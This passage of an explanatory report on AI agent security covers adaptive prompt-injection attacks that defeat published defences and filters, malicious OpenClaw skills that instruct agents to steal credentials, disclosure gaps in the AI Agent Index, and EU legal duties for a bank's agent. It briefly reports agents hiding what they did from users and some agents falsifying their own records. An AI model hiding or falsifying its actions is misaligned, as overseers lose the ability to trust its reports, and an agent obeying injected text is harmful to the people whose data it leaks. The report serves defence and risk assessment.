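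Nasr and colleagues achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One defence, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text, such as documents and tool results, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

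Filters did little better. The search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. One successful injection was a note saying that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. It reads like office business, as did the email that got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop crude attacks.

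These percentages are what an attacker achieved after a long search with plenty of computing power, so they do not mean that 95% of malicious emails would get through. In the filter tests, the attacker could also see how suspicious the filter found each attempt, which a criminal writing to a company's mailbox normally can't. The result still shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of security.

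On a subset of the tests, the human contestants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A vendor that has tested its agent only with automated attacks has probably missed some attacks that a person would find.

All 12 defences depend on a model to recognise or resist a bad instruction. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, which restrict what an agent can do after it has been fooled.

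### What repetition does to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker can send 200 emails for almost nothing. At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

The formula usually overstates the danger from blind repetition, because some tasks are harder to hijack than others. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are impossible to hijack and the other half can be hijacked in 1% of attempts. The average is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a task picked at random have only a 43% chance of success, because no number of attempts will work on an impossible task. The formula also tends to overstate the danger when an attacker resends nearly the same message, since whatever stopped it the first time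 will probably stop it again.

Published results for two Claude models show the gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which are from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures, which are for an agent that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Reported result |
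|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe suggests the same thing. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect about 7 scenarios with no successful attack. There were 24, though the difference may be partly because contestants tried some scenarios much more often than others.

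But an attacker who sees what failed can write a better attack, so p rises from one attempt to the next and the formula understates the danger. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so someone who has found one of those attacks has better than a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding with it.

If an attacker sends the same message to 200 employees of a company who all use the same assistant, the 200 outcomes will tend to be the same. The chance that anyone is hit may be well below 63%, so an attack may be less likely to succeed at all, but a message that works on one assistant may work on dozens.

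### Why a published rate does not carry over to a buyer

The same model can look secure or insecure depending on what it is connected to. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 hijacking attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical environment, a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result alone would badly mislead a buyer who planned to let the agent operate a web browser.

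The contestants also had advantages that most criminals lack. They could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. An outsider attacking an office assistant has to guess which tools it has and what the employee will ask. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message.

The rates understate the risk because they are averages that include attempts by beginners and attempts that were only experiments. A skilled attacker with a tested message can do far better than the average. A real attacker may also be able to send a second message after seeing the reply to the first, which the contest did not allow.

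The damage a hijacked agent can do also depends on the data and permissions the buyer gives it. The contest counted every successful attack equally, whether it marked an email as read or planted a backdoor in a company's code. An easily fooled agent with a read-only token may be unable to do either, but one with access to the payroll could do more damage than anything in the test.

The published rates also don't account for how many attacks an agent will face. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. To estimate that probability, a buyer would need to know how many malicious messages will reach the agent and how effective they will be.

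### What is known about criminal use

There is little public evidence on that. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents this way. This is a sign of intent, but it doesn't show that criminals have robbed a company with such tools. The attacks on Copilot and Claude in Chrome described earlier were researchers' demonstrations, and the accounts of them identify no victims.

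Contest participants, by contrast, produced tens of thousands of successful attacks in a few weeks. They had prizes and instant feedback, and broke no law. Criminals may still find it easier to send people ordinary phishing emails. They may also be hijacking agents without anyone noticing, as the contestants did whenever an agent hid what it had done. A buyer can't tell from public reports how much each of these explains the difference, and criminals could turn from phishing to agents as more companies give agents access to money.

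### When a low rate is low enough

There is a good case that the best models are already robust enough for many jobs. On the same set of attacks, Gray Swan's estimate for OpenAI's models fell by more than two thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The contest attackers had more information than a criminal would, and little documented crime has followed. The 6,000 failed emails in the public challenge that Willison described are also some evidence of this. With no successes in 6,000 independent attempts, a standard calculation puts the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, as long as later attackers are no better.

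Suppose a customer-service agent can refund up to $50 and do nothing else of consequence. If it receives one malicious message a day and OpenAI's 0.21% rate applies, it would make about three wrongful refunds every four years, costing at most $150 in total. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the loss would be under $4,000 a year, which is probably less than the company would pay someone to check every refund.

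However, attackers choose how often and how hard to try. Few people would spend a week perfecting a message to win $50, but many would to get into a payroll system, so the success rate is likely to rise with the value of what the agent can reach. Dziemian and colleagues add that an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, which gives attackers many chances. Willison similarly argues that the 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

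Each argument is right about a different kind of agent. The refund agent is safe enough mainly because of its $50 limit, and would remain so even if the model turned out to be much easier to fool than its developer believes. No published success rate can justify letting an agent empty a bank account on its own, because the buyer would be risking the whole balance on a result from someone else's test.

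For the agents in between, a buyer can learn more from running a small test than from a more precise figure in a system card. The testers need a copy of the agent with its real tools and fake data, and enough time to revise their attacks after each failure. They should count every harmful action, including those the agent discloses, and record which tasks they hijacked and how many attempts each took. A successful attack shows the buyer exactly what the agent's credentials let an attacker do next. Even if every attack fails, the agent may still be vulnerable to better attackers.

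## The AI Agent Index: what organisations can and cannot find out

A buyer can test a copy of an agent to see how that copy responds to attack, but depends on the developer for much other information, such as what the developer tested before release and whether the agent runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records how much of this information developers make public. The researchers work mostly at British and American universities, and the MATS research programme paid stipends to two of them.

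### What developers publish

The AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, selected from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, such as Claude Code. Five mainly operate a browser or a device's screen, such as Perplexity Comet. The other thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which businesses build their own agents.

For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields, on subjects ranging from price to emergency stops. They used only public information and correspondence with developers, ran no tests, and included nothing after 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four companies offered substantive comments.

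The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields and left them empty. (The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which announced the results, gives 198.) Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concern safety, or 240 in total. Of these, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants.

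| Evidence a buyer might want | What the Index found for 30 agents |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 have one |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 disclose none |
| Testing by a third party | No information for 23 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | Documented for 9 |
| Guardrails against harmful actions | None documented for 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 |
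| A programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 have one |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though this count may be too high. The Index's entry for Claude Code points to the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, and that card has a section on agentic misuse. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues write that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card.

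A model's card does not cover the tools, memory and permissions that somebody later adds to the model. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

### What an empty field means

The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something did not exist. Some of the 23 agents may therefore have been tested. A developer that commissioned thorough tests and kept the results private would get the same entry as one that never ran any.

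A filled field can also mislead, because the researchers recorded a sandbox if the developer described one, without checking that it worked. OpenAI believed in July that it had isolated its test machines, so it could have described that isolation in good faith.

The Index is also almost a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published the system cards and incident reports described earlier, but Staufer and colleagues had already found both companies to be among the developers that disclosed the most. The new cards describe models, not the agents that other businesses build on them.

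### HubSpot, its customers and the model

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships. Its Breeze product lets a business create an agent by filling in a template, without writing code. Suppose a business builds an agent that updates a customer's record whenever that customer sends an email.

OpenAI knows how it trained and tested the model it supplies. HubSpot knows how its software turns the model's output into changes to a record, but can't foresee every way customers will use Breeze. The business knows which records matter and what harm a wrong entry could do, but can't inspect the model. If someone connects an outside tool, such as a stranger's MCP server, none of the three fully controls what that tool does.

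Breeze asks for human approval by default when a business sets up an agent's actions. The business can change this, and an agent that starts automatically can then work in the background without human approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent.

HubSpot holds certifications such as SOC 2, an auditing standard for how a company protects data. It also says that a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into the product, but it gives neither the method nor the results. The certifications are useful evidence about HubSpot's own security practices, but they don't show what a customer's agent will do with a malicious email.

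The business could, and probably should, test that itself. However, HubSpot chooses the model automatically, so a change of model could make the results out of date even if the business has changed nothing. Customers in this position need to be told about such changes as much as they need the original documents.

Outside China, almost all the indexed agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This helps evaluators, who can concentrate on a handful of models, but a flaw in one model can affect many products at once.

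### OpenClaw and the access users gave it

The Index covers products that an organisation might choose to buy. A few weeks after its cut-off date, large numbers of people began installing OpenClaw, an agent that their employers had never considered. Goldman (2026) describes it as a free, open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, runs on the user's own machine and connects to services such as email and calendars.

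According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority said that users gave OpenClaw full access to their computers and programs, including email, files and online services. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, found no boundaries inside the agent between the files, the stored credentials and the network connection. OpenClaw did not require approval before deleting files or sending data out. It also stored text from web pages in the same long-term memory as the user's commands, without marking which was which. An injected instruction could therefore affect the agent long after the agent had left the page.

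Some users also made their agents reachable from the internet. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys reports that the number of instances it could see rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January. Most required a token, so a stranger who found one could not use it. But MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages and could read the credentials of connected services.

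Later counts of exposed OpenClaw instances were higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security vendor SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March, yet says exposure had fallen sharply since February. The counts probably used different methods, so they don't establish a trend.

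OpenClaw claimed more than three million users by April, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). If that is roughly right, only a small minority of instances were exposed to the internet, so an employer that scanned for its staff's agents would have missed nearly all of them.

### Malicious skills

Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are mainly files of written instructions that tell the agent how to do a job. Users share these skills on a public registry called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

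*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%). A larger scan by Bitdefender found at least 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8%). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

Many of these skills deceived the user rather than the model. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, with convincing documentation that led users to install a program that stole passwords. Other skills contained instructions for the agent to find credentials on the computer and send them out.

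The percentages are a poor measure of how many skill authors are dishonest. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, quotes Koi's finding that 335 of the 341 malicious skills it identified appeared to come from one campaign. A single attacker can quickly double the rate by uploading another thousand copies of a malicious skill.

OpenClaw's developers responded by adding automated scanning. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured how well it worked on a registry that had grown from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Three scanners gave verdicts on 61,990 of these skills, and their verdicts differed on 23,702. To see which verdicts were right, two reviewers with security experience judged 180 skills by hand, without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a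 closer look. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

These rates cover only the 276 skills that Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to archived files. The reviewers were also looking for anything that deserved human attention, a much wider category than malware, so the rates may understate how well the scanners catch outright theft. But a clean result on ClawHub is poor evidence that a skill is safe, much as Kraishan's figures suggested for MCP servers.

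Other users' opinions are not much help either, because 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment in June. Xiong and Zhang also found that 85% of the readable skills contained text suggesting they could do something sensitive, such as run commands or use the network. A web address was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills are dangerous, but it does show that few could be dismissed as harmless without being read.

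### Bans and warnings

Employers reacted quickly. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a WIRED report in which a Meta executive told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his startup to keep it away from company hardware and work-linked accounts. In South Korea, Kakao, Naver and Karrot restricted or blocked it on work devices and company networks, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) adds that OpenClaw had already caused data exposure, but that summary is AI-written and gives no details.

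MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that on 12 February the Dutch authority called such agents a "Trojan horse" and advised people and companies not to use them on sensitive systems. China went further in March. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that for some employees the ban also covered personal phones on the company's network. The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

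Some of the Chinese bodies told staff to report any copy they had already installed, so that someone could check it and perhaps remove it. This suggests the bodies had no list of installations of their own. Self-reporting also depends on the honesty of employees who may expect trouble if they admit to having a copy.

Banning one product also leaves the alternatives available. Trend Micro, a security vendor, concluded that OpenClaw amplified the existing risks of agents but introduced no new category of risk. If so, the company is little safer when an employee switches to a less famous agent with the same permissions.

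### Whether organisations can list their agents

Many organisations now have agents to list. Staufer and colleagues report that 62% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation was at least experimenting with agents. That figure may overstate how much organisations use agents, because McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and "experimenting" can mean very little.

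There is less evidence on how many agents are missing from the list. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) brings together several surveys of "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Both figures include chatbots, so the share who run unapproved agents is presumably much lower.

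IBM, which sells security services, found in 2025 that only 37% of the organisations it studied had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. These organisations had all suffered a data breach, so they may have been worse prepared than most.

The most direct evidence comes from a vendor that scanned nearly 10,000 developers' computers. Just over half had at least one MCP server, and the scan found servers that were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor also says that security teams see roughly a third of the AI their organisation uses. However, the vendor benefits from reporting that much AI use is hidden, and software developers install far more tools than most office workers do.

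Canale and Soulis explain that a normal inventory misses agents because it lists installed products, while an agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that nobody installed. Network monitoring shows an encrypted connection to some service, but not which program opened it. Looking for suspicious behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because plenty of ordinary programs also contact a remote service and run commands.

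Their own detector, for Windows computers, combines several clues, including which AI service a program contacts and what its settings files contain. They tried it on 12 artificial agents on one computer, repeating the test five times. It found every agent in most of the runs and never wrongly flagged programs that behaved like agents but contacted other services.

About one scan in three detected an agent that worked only intermittently. The detector scans every hour, and if the scans were independent, eight in a row would miss such an agent only about 4% of the time. The detector would usually miss an agent that runs once for a minute, or one that runs inside the Linux environment that Windows offers to developers. Agents that run entirely on a cloud provider's machines leave nothing on the laptop to find.

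### What people know about permissions and responsibility

An organisation can find an agent without learning whether anyone understands what it may do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The researchers, who work at universities, recruited people through their own contacts and sites such as Reddit, so the sample isn't representative.

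In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents gave both answers. The interviews suggest a possible reason. People felt confident about changes they could see and review, but much less confident about how the agent made decisions or used their data.

Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. A log of approvals is therefore not proof that anyone thought about the requests. The respondents work with software for a living, and staff in a sales or personnel department may understand the requests less well.

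There is even less evidence about who is responsible for an agent. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law and healthcare between July and September 2024. A corporate lawyer said the company had no formal AI policy and staff were working in a "gray area". Others lacked training or clear guidance, and could not tell how responsibility was divided between the developer, the provider, their employer and themselves. The interviews were about language models in general and took place before agents were common at work, so they can't show how many organisations today could name a person responsible for each agent.

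### What a buyer can fix alone

Organisations lack knowledge about agents because they have no complete inventory, they lack skills, developers withhold information, and nobody has measured some of the things organisations need to know.

A missing inventory is the easiest gap for an organisation to fix on its own. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, recommends keeping a register of each agent's purpose, permissions, business owner and technical owner. It also recommends giving every agent its own identity and revocable credentials. The mail server's log would then show which messages an agent had sent, instead of attributing them all to the employee.

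A company can also look for agents through the tokens that give access to its systems. It issued most of these tokens, so it can list them and check what uses each one. This can reveal an agent that a scan of laptops missed, though not one that works through an employee's signed-in browser. Staff will probably declare more of their agents if they can get useful ones approved. Canale and Soulis cite a modelling study in which prohibiting unapproved AI left almost as much risk as the baseline policy.

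A buyer can only partly make up for missing skills. It can train staff to recognise requests that go beyond the task, and it can hire somebody to test agents. A small company may have to pay an outside specialist, whose work it can't easily judge. Training also won't help much when an employee faces a hundred approval requests a day.

A buyer can't force a developer to disclose anything, but it can ask questions and decline to buy. It might ask whether anyone outside the company has tested the agent, which tools were connected during the test, and whether the buyer may read the report. The answers would at least show whether the agent was tested privately or not at all, which the Index could not establish. A paying customer, especially a large one, may learn more than the researchers did. Seven of the 30 agents have open-source frameworks, so a buyer with the right skills can examine part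 of those systems directly.

Developers cannot disclose what nobody has measured, such as how often agents damage data in ordinary offices. A buyer can record its own agents' failures, but one company will rarely see enough of them to estimate how often they happen. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it 1,000 tasks a month will wait ten months, on average, for the first one. Estimating the rate in a reasonable time would require records of both tasks and failures from many organisations.

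## The law that applies when an agent handles customer accounts

A buyer usually can't make a developer disclose how it tested an agent. Under the law in some industries, the buyer is still expected to find out and is responsible for what the agent does with other people's data and money.

Suppose a bank in the European Union has a support agent that reads customer records and issues refunds of up to €200. The agent also books calls with staff through a tool that an outside scheduling company runs. The bank bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a large developer's model.

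Three EU laws matter most here, though none of them mentions LLM agents by name. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to manage the risks of the computer systems they depend on.

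Two data protection regulators published papers on agents in early 2026. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, issued 71 pages of guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report that it presents as early thinking, not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO enforces the UK's own version of the GDPR, so its views don't bind an EU bank, though the two laws are still very similar.

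### Controller and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank is the controller because it chose to use an agent for support and chose what the agent can read. The other three companies are processors as long as they use the customers' data only as the bank instructs. If the model's developer also trained its own models on the conversations, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

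| Organisation | GDPR | AI Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Controller | Deployer | Regulated firm |
| Agent vendor | Processor | Provider of the AI system | Supplier |
| Model developer | Processor working for the vendor | Provider of the model | Subcontractor |
| Scheduling company | Processor | Usually none | Supplier |

A bank that built the agent itself would be both the system's provider and its deployer under the AI Act.

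The agent has no legal role of its own. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* rejects treating agents as legal entities and says organisations remain responsible even if they would like to blame the agent for errors. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the Spanish guidance warns that responsibility is harder to work out when an agent acts autonomously.

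Article 28 of the GDPR requires a data controller, such as a bank, to have a contract with every processor it uses, and a processor needs the controller's permission to bring in another. If the bank's agent found an MCP server during a task and connected to it, the agent could send customer data to someone with whom the bank has no contract. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which outside tools the agent may use.

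### Purpose and permissions

Organisations must collect personal data for specific purposes and not use it in ways that conflict with those purposes. The ICO warns that an organisation might define an agent's purpose broadly enough to cover anything the agent could do. If a bank defined the purpose as "helping customers", for example, the agent could search transactions for customers who might want a loan. With a narrower purpose, such as "answering questions about existing accounts and correcting wrong charges", the bank could check whether the agent's tool calls fit it.

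The purpose also determines how much data the agent needs. In the ICO's view, organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. It compares managing this access to least privilege. To refund a duplicate card charge, the agent needs to see that charge and its duplicate, but not ten years of transactions or anybody else's account. The bank could give the agent a token that covers only the signed-in customer and expires when the conversation ends. This would also prevent the agent from accessing other customers' records if it followed an injected instruction.

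The scheduling company needs a name, a phone number and a time. If its tool also accepts free-text notes, the agent could put account details there, by mistake or because an attacker told it to. Removing the notes field from the tool's schema would eliminate the easiest way for the agent to send those details to the company.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should start with. Some wanted the user or organisation to set the access in advance, and perhaps add more once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start, because more context helps an agent perform better. Article 25 of the GDPR supports the narrower approach, since it requires organisations to use, by default, only the data needed for each purpose.

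Bank records can also reveal sensitive facts that nobody set out to collect. A payment to a clinic may indicate an illness, and a regular payment to a union indicates membership. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and union membership. The ICO advises organisations to check whether an agent could infer such facts, even when its purpose doesn't require them. If a tool returns only the disputed charge, the agent has much less to infer from.

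If an agent wrongly notes that a customer admitted making a payment, staff and other agents may rely on that note for years. The ICO calls the spread of such errors "cascading hallucinations". The bank should mark which entries the agent wrote, so that it can find and correct any errors in them.

### Security and the impact assessment

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and regular tests of whether it works. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but OpenAI advises designers to assume that some manipulation will succeed. A bank that gave its agent a token with access to every account would therefore have difficulty showing that its security was appropriate to the risk.

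In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was adequate. The bank's proof would include its token scopes, its own attack tests and its logs.

The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. An agent that reads financial records and can make decisions about customers probably needs one. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. For this agent, a useful assessment would list every tool, the scope of every credential, and the worst result of each tool call. The bank must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when the bank adds a tool or a supplier alters one, so its contracts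 should require suppliers to announce changes.

### When the agent refuses a refund

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a €5 goodwill refund almost certainly has no such effect. But automatically refusing to refund a payment the customer did not authorise would probably have one, because EU payment law generally entitles customers to that refund.

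The bank may automate such decisions if a contract with the customer makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the customer must be able to contest the decision and have a person review it.

Requiring an employee's approval may not solve the problem. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as a decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it. A bank would have a weak defence if its employee approved credit refusals by default, as some practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey did with permission requests.

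A simple alternative is to let the agent grant refunds up to its limit but pass every refusal of a disputed payment to a person. The log should record what that person saw and how often they disagreed with the agent. If they never disagree, they may be approving the agent's refusals without properly reviewing them.

### A leak through the scheduling tool

Suppose the bank did give the agent a token for every account. An attacker sends support a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent copies 300 customers' details into the notes of a booking that the attacker can read.

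Under the GDPR, the bank must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. If the scheduling company notices the leak first, it must tell the bank without undue delay.

DORA sets a separate timetable for reporting incidents. The bank must classify the incident by criteria such as the number of customers affected, the data lost and the cost. If the incident is major, the bank must notify its financial regulator within four hours of classifying it, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice and a final one within another month.

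The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental loss and destruction, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS could count even without an attacker if the lost records contained personal data.

To write these reports, the bank has to know whose records the agent read and where it sent them. The database log may show only that 300 requests used a valid token, so the bank also needs a record of each tool call, with its inputs, its result, and the conversation that led to it. Ordinary agent software may not keep a full enough record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a benchmark in which every framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence about what caused an agent's actions.

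Saving everything the agent reads would create a second store of customer data, which the bank would have to protect and eventually delete. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) suggests storing references to sensitive records, rather than copies, where possible.

Fatouros and colleagues propose a design for financial firms in which every task carries a "Security Context" that lists the user, the permitted tools and data, and an expiry time. Software outside the model refuses and logs any tool call that lacks this list or goes beyond it. No part of the system can widen the list during a task. The design would have stopped the agent from reading other customers' records if the list covered only one customer. Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge that attacks within the permitted scope need other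 defences, and they offer a plan for testing the design but no results from a working bank.

They also describe an append-only log, in which nobody can alter old entries, as a requirement of DORA's Article 17 and the AI Act's Article 14. This overstates both articles. Article 17 requires firms to record incidents and have a process for handling them, while Article 14 concerns human oversight. An append-only log is still a good choice, especially since METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records.

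### What DORA requires of outside suppliers

Under DORA, the bank remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it relies on a supplier. It must assess a technology supplier before signing a contract and keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. Each contract must cover matters such as where the supplier keeps data, how it protects the data, and what help it will give after an incident.

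The bank must meet more requirements if the service supports a "critical or important function". It then needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business. An agent that handles most reports of stolen cards might support such a function, but one that only tells customers when branches open is unlikely to.

These rules would give the bank some of the information that Staufer and colleagues could not find for most of the agents they studied. They also rule out tools on MCP servers from anonymous publishers, who cannot sign the contract. A small bank may still have little bargaining power against the few companies that make leading models. DORA partly addresses this by letting EU authorities directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector.

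### When the AI Act treats the agent as high-risk

The AI Act gives different duties to the companies behind the agent. The model's developer must document the model, give system builders the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The vendor, as provider of the system, must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The bank, as deployer, has few specific duties under the Act unless the system is high-risk.

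The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Answering questions, booking calls and refunding charges are not on the list, but the agent would become high-risk if the bank used it to decide who gets an overdraft. If the vendor had not intended that use, the bank would take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

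A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, design it for human oversight, protect it against attack and make it log events automatically. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A bank that uses the system to score credit must also assess the effects on customers' fundamental rights.

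These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, as the National Law Review reported that month. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The bank's duties under the GDPR and DORA already apply.

The Act categorizes systems by their intended purpose and largely ignores what their credentials permit. It treats a model that scores loan applications as high-risk even if the model has no tools, but not an agent intended for customer service whose token could empty every account. This is because the high-risk list mainly covers uses that could deny people something important, such as a job or a loan. A bank that relied on these categories to decide which agents needed the most security would therefore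 miss some of the most dangerous ones.

### Whether the Act's model rules ignore tools

Chu argues that the Act leaves agents largely unregulated, and that its rules for general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) "focus on training data and copyright, not runtime tool ecosystems". This description fits part of Article 53 but omits Article 55.

Article 55 applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A developer can hardly assess the risks of a model's use without considering that customers will connect it to tools.

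The annexes to these articles are more explicit about tools. One criterion the Commission uses to decide whether a model has systemic risk is the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Developers must also tell system builders how the model can interact with outside software.

Chu is right that the Act does not mention the Model Context Protocol, and its rules on AI models put no duties on someone who merely publishes a tool. Article 55 deals with systemic risk, which means harm on a very large scale. It could require a developer to test whether its model can break into other companies' networks, as OpenAI's did in July, but it would not require anyone to check whether a bank's refund limit was too high.

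Chu's stronger point is that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risk and autonomy, but doesn't specify which of an agent's 30 steps a person should review. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have defences, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. That wording seems broad enough to include an injected instruction, although Chu thinks the Act fails to address attacks that arrive through tool results.

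### Who pays for the damage

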